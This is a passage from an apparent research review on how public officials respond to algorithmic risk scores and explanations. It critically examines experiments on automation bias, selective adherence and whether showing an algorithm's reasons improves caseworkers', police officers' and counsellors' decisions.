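Several findings suggest that officials prefer systems they understand. Ahn and Chen found a link between familiarity and support. Berman, De Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) interviewed Swedish professionals about AI that assesses how much support jobseekers need, and the reactions were mostly negative. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), poor transparency and a weak understanding of AI were among the factors that made attitudes more negative.

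These surveys do not establish that an agency can raise willingness by publishing an explanation. Officials who already like a system may use it more and learn how it works along the way, so their willingness may come before their understanding. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 75 per cent of AI users were optimistic about AI in their field, against under 40 per cent of non-users, but they say they cannot rule out that optimism led to use. An official may also rate software as transparent because they like it, even if they cannot say what raises a score.

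A third factor, such as managers' attitudes, can also produce the correlation. In a hypothetical example, two benefits offices have 100 caseworkers each. In the first, which has a supportive manager, 80 caseworkers find the software understandable. In the second, which has a hostile manager, 20 do. In each office, caseworkers are equally likely to welcome the software whether or not they find it understandable, but the rate is 70 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. When the two offices' answers are pooled, 62 of the 100 caseworkers who find the software understandable welcome it (56 from the first office and 6 from the second), compared with 38 of the 100 who do not find it understandable. The gap is 24 points, although understanding made no difference in either office.

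Makridis reports that 65 per cent of public employees whose managers strongly supported AI used it frequently, against 37 per cent where support was low. Managers' support could plausibly explain this difference, but the finding is a correlation, and managers may be keener on AI in offices where it is more useful.

Valuing transparency is also different from responding to it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a self-selected panel of 29 people who discussed AI in medicine. Thirteen had never heard of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. Learning what explanations can and cannot do did not relieve the panel members' concerns, and their requests changed little. They wanted more transparency as the AI's role moved from informing a patient towards choosing a treatment. The panel was small and its members were not officials, but their answers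 show that people readily endorse transparency in a questionnaire.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment on whether information changes managers' willingness to adopt AI. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American and British managers, not specifically from the public sector, to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or neither. The video on displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average manager who saw it was less keen than roughly two-thirds of those who saw the neutral video.

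Participants were randomly assigned to videos, so the effect on their stated intentions is causal. But it concerns information about what AI might do to jobs, not about how an algorithm reaches its output. That information lowered stated intentions, so agencies cannot assume that openness will win over their staff.

### Training and confidence

Training raises officials' self-reported confidence in using AI, at least by the end of the course. In a New York State pilot that Government Technology covered, 41 per cent of participants had never used generative AI and 87 per cent had no earlier training. By the end, overall confidence had risen by 36 per cent.

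Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of that rise came from the lessons. Participants also received a secure AI assistant to practise with, and using it for a few weeks might have raised their confidence even without the lessons. Some would have become more confident anyway as AI spread through their offices. The state could have separated these causes by giving some staff the assistant first and the course later.

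A caseworker who must judge recommendations needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong. A good course on that might leave her less confident in the software, so more confidence is not necessarily an improvement. Skitka assessed her training on over-reliance by counting people's errors in the simulator, which is a better test than asking how they felt afterwards.

### Stated willingness and actual conduct

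Self-reports about AI at work can be unreliable. Esnaashari and colleagues asked people which official guidelines they knew. Nine per cent of American respondents claimed to know the British government's generative AI framework for its own staff, compared with 8 per cent of British respondents and nearly 30 per cent of South African respondents. Some were probably choosing whatever sounded familiar or made them look good, and people could answer questions about their willingness to use AI in the same way.

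Intentions may still predict voluntary use fairly well in aggregate. In 2024, 44 per cent of Giesecke's respondents thought they would probably be using generative AI a year later, and Gallup put AI use at 43 per cent in late 2025. The match is partly luck, because the two surveys covered different people and different kinds of AI. Neither followed individuals to see whether they acted on their intentions.

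That reasoning does not apply to a scoring system, which an official can seldom refuse to use. For *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (2026), Otto and Donaghy surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for British civil service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. Only 29 per cent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66 per cent wanted more of a say in how their department adopts it. The respondents are fairly senior, and a caseworker in a local office may well have less influence.

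Once an agency has decided to use an algorithm, an official's willingness can affect only how she treats its output. She may ignore the score, work around it, or follow it closely while disliking it. A caseworker who told a researcher that she opposed scoring would still see 0.81 beside the painter's name. If she feared being blamed for overriding the score, she might refer him sooner than a colleague who had welcomed the software.

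## Experiments on whether officials defer to algorithms

Experiments come closer than surveys to showing how officials behave, because the researcher chooses both the advice and the evidence against it, then observes what people decide. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with ordinary citizens and one with civil servants.

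### Three teachers and a score

They modelled the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good reputation. Each participant played a member of a high-school board and had to choose which of three new teachers on trial contracts to let go, because the school could keep only two.

For each of three teachers, a small table gave a personnel officer's short evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. One evaluation was positive, one was mixed and one was negative. The teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8.

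Some participants saw the teacher who scored 4 with the positive evaluation and the rest saw her with the mixed one, so anyone who let her go was following the score against the written evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc told a random half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

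Earlier experiments on risk scores compared people who saw an algorithm's score with people who saw none. Any difference could come from trust in software or from respect for any number that seems to come from an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could separate the two because they also tested scores attributed to consultants.

In February 2020, 605 members of the public did the task. Dutch school boards include lay volunteers, so citizens do make decisions of this kind. Of the participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, 11.5 per cent let the teacher who scored 4 go, compared with 11.9 per cent of those who thought consultants had produced them. In a second study in March, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Across both studies, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.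 About four in five participants let the teacher with the negative evaluation go.

These numbers rule out a large effect of getting advice from an algorithm rather than from consultants, but not a small one. If 10.5 per cent of people follow consultants, the share who follow an algorithm could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 15 per cent, based on the 95 per cent confidence interval.

### What the low rates rule out

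The comparison detects only whether participants defer more to an algorithm than to a person. If every participant had blindly obeyed both the algorithm and the consultants, the two rates would have been equal and the test would have found no automation bias. In this experiment, only about one participant in nine followed either.

However, the low rates are hard to interpret because the task has no right answer. Participants had an accuracy figure for the score but not for the personnel officer. They could reasonably dismiss the teacher who scored 4 if they believed the 95 per cent accuracy figure, or keep her if they trusted a colleague's observations more than a forecast. The experiment therefore can't show whether the people who overrode the score gave it appropriate weight or neglected good advice.

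The task also made the contrary evidence almost impossible to miss. The table of teachers is much closer to Skitka's written scenarios than to her flight simulator, where students mostly had not looked at their gauges. The experiment therefore tests only for the strong form of automation bias, where people follow the machine despite seeing the contrary evidence, and not whether a caseworker with three minutes would scroll down to the sister's letter. The International AI Safety Report (2026) likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

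A score of 4 out of 10 is also a fairly mild warning. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of real caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. More of the Dutch participants might have followed a score of 1.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that inexperience with algorithms also helps explain why their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare, where people work every day with automation that is nearly always right. Only 21 per cent of the participants who saw algorithmic scores in the first two studies had heard of public bodies using algorithms. Deference might grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

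### The teacher's surname

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. For others, the teacher with the 4 was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent let her go when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one.

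Those rates represent 47 of 383 people and 35 of 409. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of .083, above the conventional limit of .05. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also report a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and gives .042. The one-sided test is defensible because they registered the prediction in advance, but the result is fragile because it depends on the choice of test. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 per cent and was not significant on either test.

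The evidence for selective adherence is weaker still when the advice comes from an algorithm. With scores from consultants, the share of participants who let the teacher go rose from 6.2 per cent when the teacher had a Dutch surname to 12.9 per cent when the surname was Moroccan. With scores from an algorithm, the share rose from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, because the difference between the two increases could be due to chance (p = .147). But the one-point increase for the algorithm could also be due to chance.

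A more basic problem is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. Suppose that 4 in every 100 participants would let any teacher with a Moroccan surname go, whatever her score, and that the rest would treat her as they would a Dutch teacher. The share who let her go would rise from 8.6 to 12.3 per cent, the same rise as in the experiment, even if nobody used the advice selectively. To separate selective adherence from plain discrimination, the experiment would need to show some participants El Amrani with a score of 8. Plain discrimination would produce about the same ethnic gap at both scores, while selective adherence would produce a larger gap at the low score.

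### Civil servants after a scandal

In February 2021, 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies did the same task. The algorithm's recommendation was followed by 4.8 per cent and the consultants' by 8.6 per cent (p = .006). The ethnic difference reversed, with 5.0 per cent letting the teacher go when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one (p = .020).

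| Share who let the low-scored teacher go | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to bad algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, but the difference was not significant.

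That comparison is weaker evidence for the scandal explanation than it seems. In a group of 498, even a gap as large as the one in the full sample would probably not have been statistically significant. Civil servants who know about public algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as working more closely with technology or following politics.

Social desirability, the wish to give answers that make one look good, could also explain these results. The civil servants were answering a panel with links to the government, a month after a discrimination scandal had brought down a government. Distrusting the algorithm and sparing El Amrani were both respectable choices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc promised anonymity and prefer the explanation that officials had learned from the scandal. But they observed only questionnaire answers, so the scandal could have changed how officials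 wanted to appear without changing how they would treat a real file.

The civil servants were also older than the citizens in the second study (55 on average, against 47), more often male and more highly educated. Among the civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that age, sex or education altered the response to the algorithm. The task also differed slightly, because every civil servant saw the version in which the teacher with the 4 had the best evaluation. These differences don't undermine the comparison between algorithm and consultants, since each civil servant was randomly assigned to see one or the other, but they make it hard to say why civil servants and citizens responded differently. Running the experiment on citizens as well in February 2021 would have helped separate the effect of the date from that of occupation.

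### Risk scores for black and white defendants

An earlier American experiment gave advice that pointed both ways for both groups, including the combination missing from the Dutch experiment. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw an algorithm's risk score. Green and Chen had trained the algorithm on court records without using race or gender, but the profiles showed both.

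All the defendants had been released before trial, so Green and Chen knew whether each had broken the conditions of release. They paid participants according to the formula 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the conditions and 0 if not. A prediction of 30 per cent for a defendant who did not break them earned 0.91. Seeing the algorithm's score raised the average payment from 0.756 to 0.786. The algorithm alone would have earned 0.807, and most participants would have earned more by copying it.

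Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the algorithm, a skill people need if they are to act as a safeguard. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence for each defendant as (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*), where *c* is the average estimate of people without the score, *t* is the average estimate of people with it, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score estimate 30 per cent, people with it estimate 42 per cent and the score is 50 per cent, influence is 0.6, because the estimate moved six-tenths of the way from 30 to 50.

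When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (p = .02). The unaided estimate already includes any prejudice people have without advice, so this gap reflects a difference in how they responded to the advice. It is better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch result, although the practical effect was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .076).

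Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did more often for black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent). Further analysis linked these departures to prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but found no significant link to race itself. The score already included these records, so participants were in effect counting them twice, and black defendants in the data had longer records on average. An official could therefore treat one group more harshly without holding any stereotype, because she does not know what the score includes. A global explanation that listed the inputs might prevent this, but Green and Chen did not test one.

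In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 lay people to predict risk and to decide either whether to detain defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing an algorithm's risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed their decisions at a given level of perceived risk. In the loan task, participants became less willing to approve loans to applicants at the same perceived risk, which cut government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 per cent.

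McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts a shift of this kind when officials fear blame for overriding a recommendation, but these participants had no team leader to blame them. Green and Chen think that a risk score may make people pay more attention to risk and less to other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. If so, the software would still change officials' decisions even if nobody audited their overrides.

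Green and Chen acknowledge that lay people are not judges, but they cite an experiment in which risk assessments also influenced judges. The 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. As with the Dutch teachers, nobody could tell from the decisions alone whether the score had changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

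### Aircraft, advice and army cadets

Undue deference is easier to identify when a task has a right answer that participants can check. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to judge by the shape of the wings and tail, practised on five aircraft, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers, they received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

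Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when both were described as thoroughly tested, but more often for the AI when both were described as still in testing. This suggests that how an agency describes its software could matter as much as whether the advice comes from software, and it does not show a general preference for machines.

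Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate amount of prior experience with AI were the most likely to switch to its answer. On an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more use it with better judgment.

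But these figures count switches from a wrong answer to a right one the same as switches from right to wrong. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The peak in the middle of the index therefore shows where participants switched most, which is not necessarily where they deferred too much. The study also did not randomly assign participants' experience of AI.

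Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In a statistical model of the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The raw rates are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

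Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can recognise an aircraft have less reason to defer to the AI. But a clear difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience of it. The true difference may be even larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably in that position more often.

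Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, and they call this algorithm aversion. That label is doubtful because they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the totals are so large that they seem to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them.

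Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training might explain why they resisted wrong advice, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had seen chatbots make mistakes. The cadets were all at West Point, an American academy that selects its students, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also volunteered for the survey and earned a small amount of course credit.

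The cadets' result is best read as evidence that some groups resist bad advice much better than others. It is little guide to how often welfare office staff would follow such advice. Cadets resemble civil servants in that they train for a public profession, expect to answer to superiors and will have to work with whatever systems their employer buys. But these cadets were about 23 years old, had not yet started the job and were looking at pictures of wings. A benefits caseworker judges people, often has no correct answer to check against, and has other files waiting.

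### Less discretion and less accountability

Officials may also defer because AI changes how they see their own role. Wang, Xie and Li (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats*, compared AI with human decision-making in a survey experiment. With AI, street-level bureaucrats felt they had less discretion but were more willing to implement the decision. Perhaps officials find a decision easier to carry out when it is less their own.

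Felt accountability may also fall. *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 399 respondents read short scenarios about street-level work. The scenarios varied whether the official had help from AI. They also varied gender representation, which in this field generally means that an official shares the gender of the citizens she serves. The researchers measured whether respondents expected to have to account for a decision, and whether they thought the people who might question them had the right to do so and knew enough to judge.

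AI assistance made respondents feel less accountable, mainly by weakening their expectation that they would have to account for the decision. This seemed to happen because they felt they had less discretion. Gender representation made the decline larger, which the researchers had not expected.

The evidence that discretion affects accountability is weaker than the evidence for the effect of AI itself. The researchers randomly chose which respondents read about AI, but did not assign them different amounts of discretion. Someone who thinks the computer is in charge might report less discretion and less accountability without one causing the other. An experiment that kept the AI the same and varied only the official's freedom to override it would test the link directly.

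It is also unclear whether an official who feels less accountable would defer more. If AI assistance halved the penalty for wrong overrides in the earlier example based on McLaughlin and Spiess, the official's threshold for investigating a flagged claimant would rise from 1/3 to 2/5, and she would override more flags. But if she felt less responsible only for errors she made by following the software, as Cummings's idea of a moral buffer implies, she would override fewer. The experiment measured how accountable participants felt for the decision in general, so its results are compatible with either outcome.

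### Serving officials and repeated use

Officials who believe an algorithm's prediction may still not respond to it as intended. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, ran a field experiment in public employment agencies, where caseworkers received predictions of how long each jobseeker would remain unemployed. The predictions were supposed to make caseworkers spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed where they put their effort, but not in the intended way. A researcher who had measured only whether caseworkers believed the algorithm would have counted the intervention as a success.

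*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested software that organised analysts' work in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Some analysts received lists of cases from their managers, and others from an algorithm. Analysts with algorithmic lists completed 5 percentage points fewer cases on time, which suggests that the managers' discretion had been useful. The researchers also attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. Officials followed these dates to some extent, although they were only suggestions and gave no advice on how to decide a case.

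For advice about individual people, the cleanest design is to show one official the algorithm's recommendations in some real cases but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a serving judge received risk scores and a recommendation about release for randomly selected defendants. Random selection made the defendants with and without recommendations alike on average, so any systematic difference between the judge's decisions in the two groups must come from the advice.

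The trial's result may still not predict what would happen if the court used the scores in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who either defers to the recommendation or decides as she would have without it. If she defers with probability *J*, and her own decision would have matched the recommendation with probability *m*, the two agree with probability *J* + (1 − *J*)*m*. With *J* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.7, they agree in 76 per cent of cases, although she defers in only 20 per cent. In one version of the model, *J* rises with the share of cases that carry a recommendation, because the judge gets used to them. A trial that scored half the cases would then underestimate how often she would defer once every case had a score.

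Experience with an algorithm could make officials more or less likely to defer to it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned away from a model after seeing it err. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The Dutch participants made a single decision about three teachers. A caseworker who has seen two hundred flags turn out to be right has better grounds than they did for trusting the software, and may be less likely to notice the sister's letter in the next file.

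## Experiments on showing officials the algorithm's reasons

Agencies hope that caseworkers who are used to a reliable score will read a file more carefully if they can also see why the software flagged it. Very few experiments test this by giving real officials the same recommendations with and without reasons, including some wrong ones. Two experiments used serving officials (police officers and job counsellors), while the others relied mainly on students, retired officers or people recruited online.

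### Police officers and predicted escape routes

In May 2021, Selten and colleagues invited about 400 Dutch police officers to an online experiment. The final sample of 124 officers completed 294 scenarios in total. In each scenario, the officer was asked to help seal off the area after a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine or a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape route and recommended one of two locations on a map. The officer then chose where to go.

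The researchers had learned from interviews which location officers would think right. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always drive away along a highway, so the location near the highway fit their professional judgment and the other did not. The researchers randomly varied which location the AI recommended and whether a one-sentence local explanation came with it. The explanation for the highway location was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the explanation for the other was that officers there would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

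Officers then answered five questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they trusted the recommendation. The table shows the average for each group.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clashed with professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Agreed with professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement with professional judgment raised trust by 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Explanations raised it by an estimated 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40, p = .328), which could easily be chance. Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation, but the two intervals overlap considerably and the sample is too small to support such a firm ranking.

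Explanations may also have raised trust only when the recommendation clashed with the officers' judgment. In those cases, average trust was 0.25 points higher with an explanation. When the recommendation agreed with their judgment, an explanation made no difference, perhaps because officers already knew that robbers use highways. The gap between these two effects could be due to chance (p = .42), and the experiment was probably too small to detect a gap of this size even if it were real.

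Each explanation was also only one sentence, which gave a fact about offenders but not what data the system had used or how certain the recommendation was. Officers rated the explained recommendations as more detailed, so they noticed the extra sentence, but they may not have learned anything from it. A longer explanation, or one that revealed a mistake, might have had a different effect.

Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, and each extra point of trust raised the odds by about 28 per cent (p = .045). If explanations affected decisions only through trust, a 0.13-point gain in trust would raise the odds of following by about 3 per cent, which is far too little for this study to detect. The main analysis tested whether explanations changed trust but did not test whether they changed where officers went.

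Neither location was correct, so the experiment can't show whether officers relied on the AI appropriately. Selten and colleagues interpret the effect of agreement as confirmation bias, but a rational officer could show the same pattern. Suppose an officer is 80 per cent sure that the suspects took the highway and knows the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If the AI recommends the highway, the chance that it is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. If it recommends the other location, the chance is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 50 per cent. She should therefore trust the AI much more when it agrees with her. To detect bias, researchers would need to know how accurate the officers' own judgment was.

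### Job counsellors who disagree with the reasons

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union made real assessments. Field experiments on such systems are still at an early stage, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. This one is especially useful because it recorded what later happened to the jobseekers.

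From October 2019 to June 2020, a machine-learned model rated each new jobseeker's risk of remaining unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. All 156 counsellors saw the rating and the underlying risk score, and could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw the six factors that had contributed most to the rating, while the 77 at three other centres did not. The researchers picked the factors using SHAP, which estimates how much each input moved a prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs.

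Explanations made the final assessments less accurate in the 5,728 cases the model rated high risk. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower with explanations than without when the listed factors did not include a college education, and about 14 points lower when they did.

College education was the one factor on which the model and the counsellors clearly disagreed. The model associated it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower graduates' risk ratings. Wan and colleagues think the explanations drew counsellors' attention to this disagreement and away from other facts about the jobseeker. Most of the additional harm occurred when counsellors changed the rating. This finding is less certain than the overall one because the explanations may also have affected which ratings counsellors changed.

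If the painter's caseworker saw "self-employed" listed among the reasons for a low score, she might react the same way. She believes tradesmen under-report cash, so the reason would look to her like proof that the software was wrong. She might then refer a painter whose file contained nothing else of concern.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) examined the counsellors' confidence in the same experiment. Counsellors rated their confidence in each final assessment from 1 to 5. The effect of explanations on confidence was 0.28 points higher when at least four of the six listed factors were ones counsellors generally treated as important than when none were. The gap fell to 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two such factors. Part of the difference arose because confidence fell when an explanation did not match what counsellors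 already believed.

These findings fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people use whatever supports the conclusion they prefer. They also fit a simpler explanation, that counsellors misunderstood the list. SHAP describes what moved the model's prediction, but Wan and colleagues point out that people easily mistake such a list for a list of causes of unemployment. The model used 95 inputs, and a degree might have raised the predicted risk only in combination with several others, which a counsellor who saw "college education" on her screen had no way to know.

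The harm from explanations is less certain than the published p-values suggest. The researchers randomly assigned six job centres rather than 156 counsellors, but their analysis apparently treats every case as independent. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the three centres with explanations had the three worst results, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20. The comparison between cases with and without college education is somewhat stronger evidence, because it removes any difference between centres that affected all cases equally.

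The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted hiring during the trial, so the counsellors' belief that graduates find work sooner may have been correct in an ordinary year. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that officials can know things the algorithm doesn't, in which case seeing where they disagree with it could improve their decisions. The agency cannot know in advance whether it will, and the counsellors couldn't find out because they received no feedback on their accuracy.

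Wan and colleagues suggest teaching officials how an algorithm works in general and where it fails, instead of relying on a list of reasons for each case. Selten and colleagues also recommend testing global explanations, which neither experiment did.

### Readable rules and opaque predictions

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues compared two kinds of algorithm on decisions that had right answers. They used 30 cases based on requests for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands, all with uncontested outcomes. Participants read the relevant law and then granted or refused each request.

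Some participants had no algorithm. Others received recommendations from a system of business rules and could look at the rules and data behind each one. A third group received recommendations from machine learning, with an estimate of certainty but no reasons. The researchers made half of each algorithm's recommendations wrong and did not tell participants how often to expect errors.

Most participants were master's students on programmes that prepare people for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough officials. The participants classed as "experienced" had applied for a Dutch permit themselves and were mainly international students. Their experience was very different from that of an official who has decided hundreds of applications.

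The researchers reported how many decisions were correct but not how often participants caught the algorithm's errors. We can still calculate the minimum number they caught. The algorithm was right in 15 of 30 recommendations, so following its advice could produce at most 15 correct answers, and any more must have come from overriding wrong advice.

| Support | Experience of applying | Correct decisions out of 30 | Wrong recommendations overridden |
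|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 21.20 | – |
| None | Yes | 25.20 | – |
| Machine learning | No | 23.13 | At least 54% |
| Machine learning | Yes | 26.17 | At least 74% |
| Business rules | No | 24.33 | At least 62% |
| Business rules | Yes | 27.27 | At least 82% |

Participants therefore caught most of the errors, though even the experienced ones missed some. Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI combined with experience helps people detect wrong suggestions. Their figures show that each helped, but not that the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Inexperienced participants made 1.20 more correct decisions with business rules than with machine learning, and experienced participants made 1.10 more. Experience helped most when there was no algorithm, which suggests that experienced participants were better at applying immigration law and not especially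 good at noticing software errors.

Business rules had a modest advantage over machine learning of 1.15 decisions in 30 across both levels of experience. The p-value for that difference is about .03, calculated from the published spread of scores and assuming each score came from a different person.

A greater problem is that the two conditions differed in much more than transparency. Business rules tend to fail on exceptions that nobody wrote down, while the machine-learned system failed partly because the researchers trained it on skewed data. Participants may have found one kind of mistake easier to notice than the other, whatever the screen showed. Only the machine-learned system gave a certainty figure, which may have made some wrong advice more persuasive. The rules also restated parts of the law, so participants could have used them as a checklist and ignored the recommendation.

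The participants' scores make this last possibility more plausible. Each decision was either to grant or to refuse, and half the recommendations were wrong, so following the advice every time would have been no more accurate than guessing at random. Yet participants with the opaque system made 24.65 correct decisions on average, against 23.20 for those without an algorithm. Something other than the quality of the advice must have helped them, perhaps having a proposal to check against the law.

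A cleaner experiment would give two equal groups the same recommendations from one rule-based system but let only one group see the rules. A third group could see the rules without any recommendation. If the third group did as well as the group that saw both, the benefit would come from a clear statement of the law, which an agency could provide on paper.

### Text, charts or both

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) varied how the same algorithm presented its reasons. Participants chose where police should patrol, with help from a simulated AI assistant. They saw its recommendation with no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or one combining both. These explanations were far more detailed than the police officers' single sentence, giving a confidence score, the percentage weight of each factor, sources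 of uncertainty, a similar past case and the weather.

The first participants were twelve retired Dutch police officers, chosen partly because serving officers were reluctant to join during the debate over the EU's new AI law. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 180 lay people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a location, saw the assistant's choice and made a final decision.

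None of the explanations improved appropriate trust, measured partly by whether people followed correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. Retired officers who saw the hybrid version rated their trust in the assistant at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other versions. But only about three officers saw each version, and the researchers report no significance test for this difference. Lay participants found the visual and hybrid versions more useful than no explanation, but did not trust the assistant significantly more (p = .479).

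The retired officers chose the correct location in about four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in about three. The assistant was right in four rounds. By design, the investigation notes pointed to the correct location in five, so participants would have done better by ignoring the assistant and following the notes every time.

Perhaps no explanation could have helped here. The patrols were imaginary, so the researchers had to decide which location counted as correct in each round. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains some sign of it, and the design did not guarantee that wrong recommendations would come with weaker reasons than right ones.

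Half the retired officers said they reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the recommendation. Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much work. More detailed explanations apparently made them defer more. The retired officer whose words gave the paper its title objected that no explanation could make a biased system trustworthy.

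### How an explanation can increase errors

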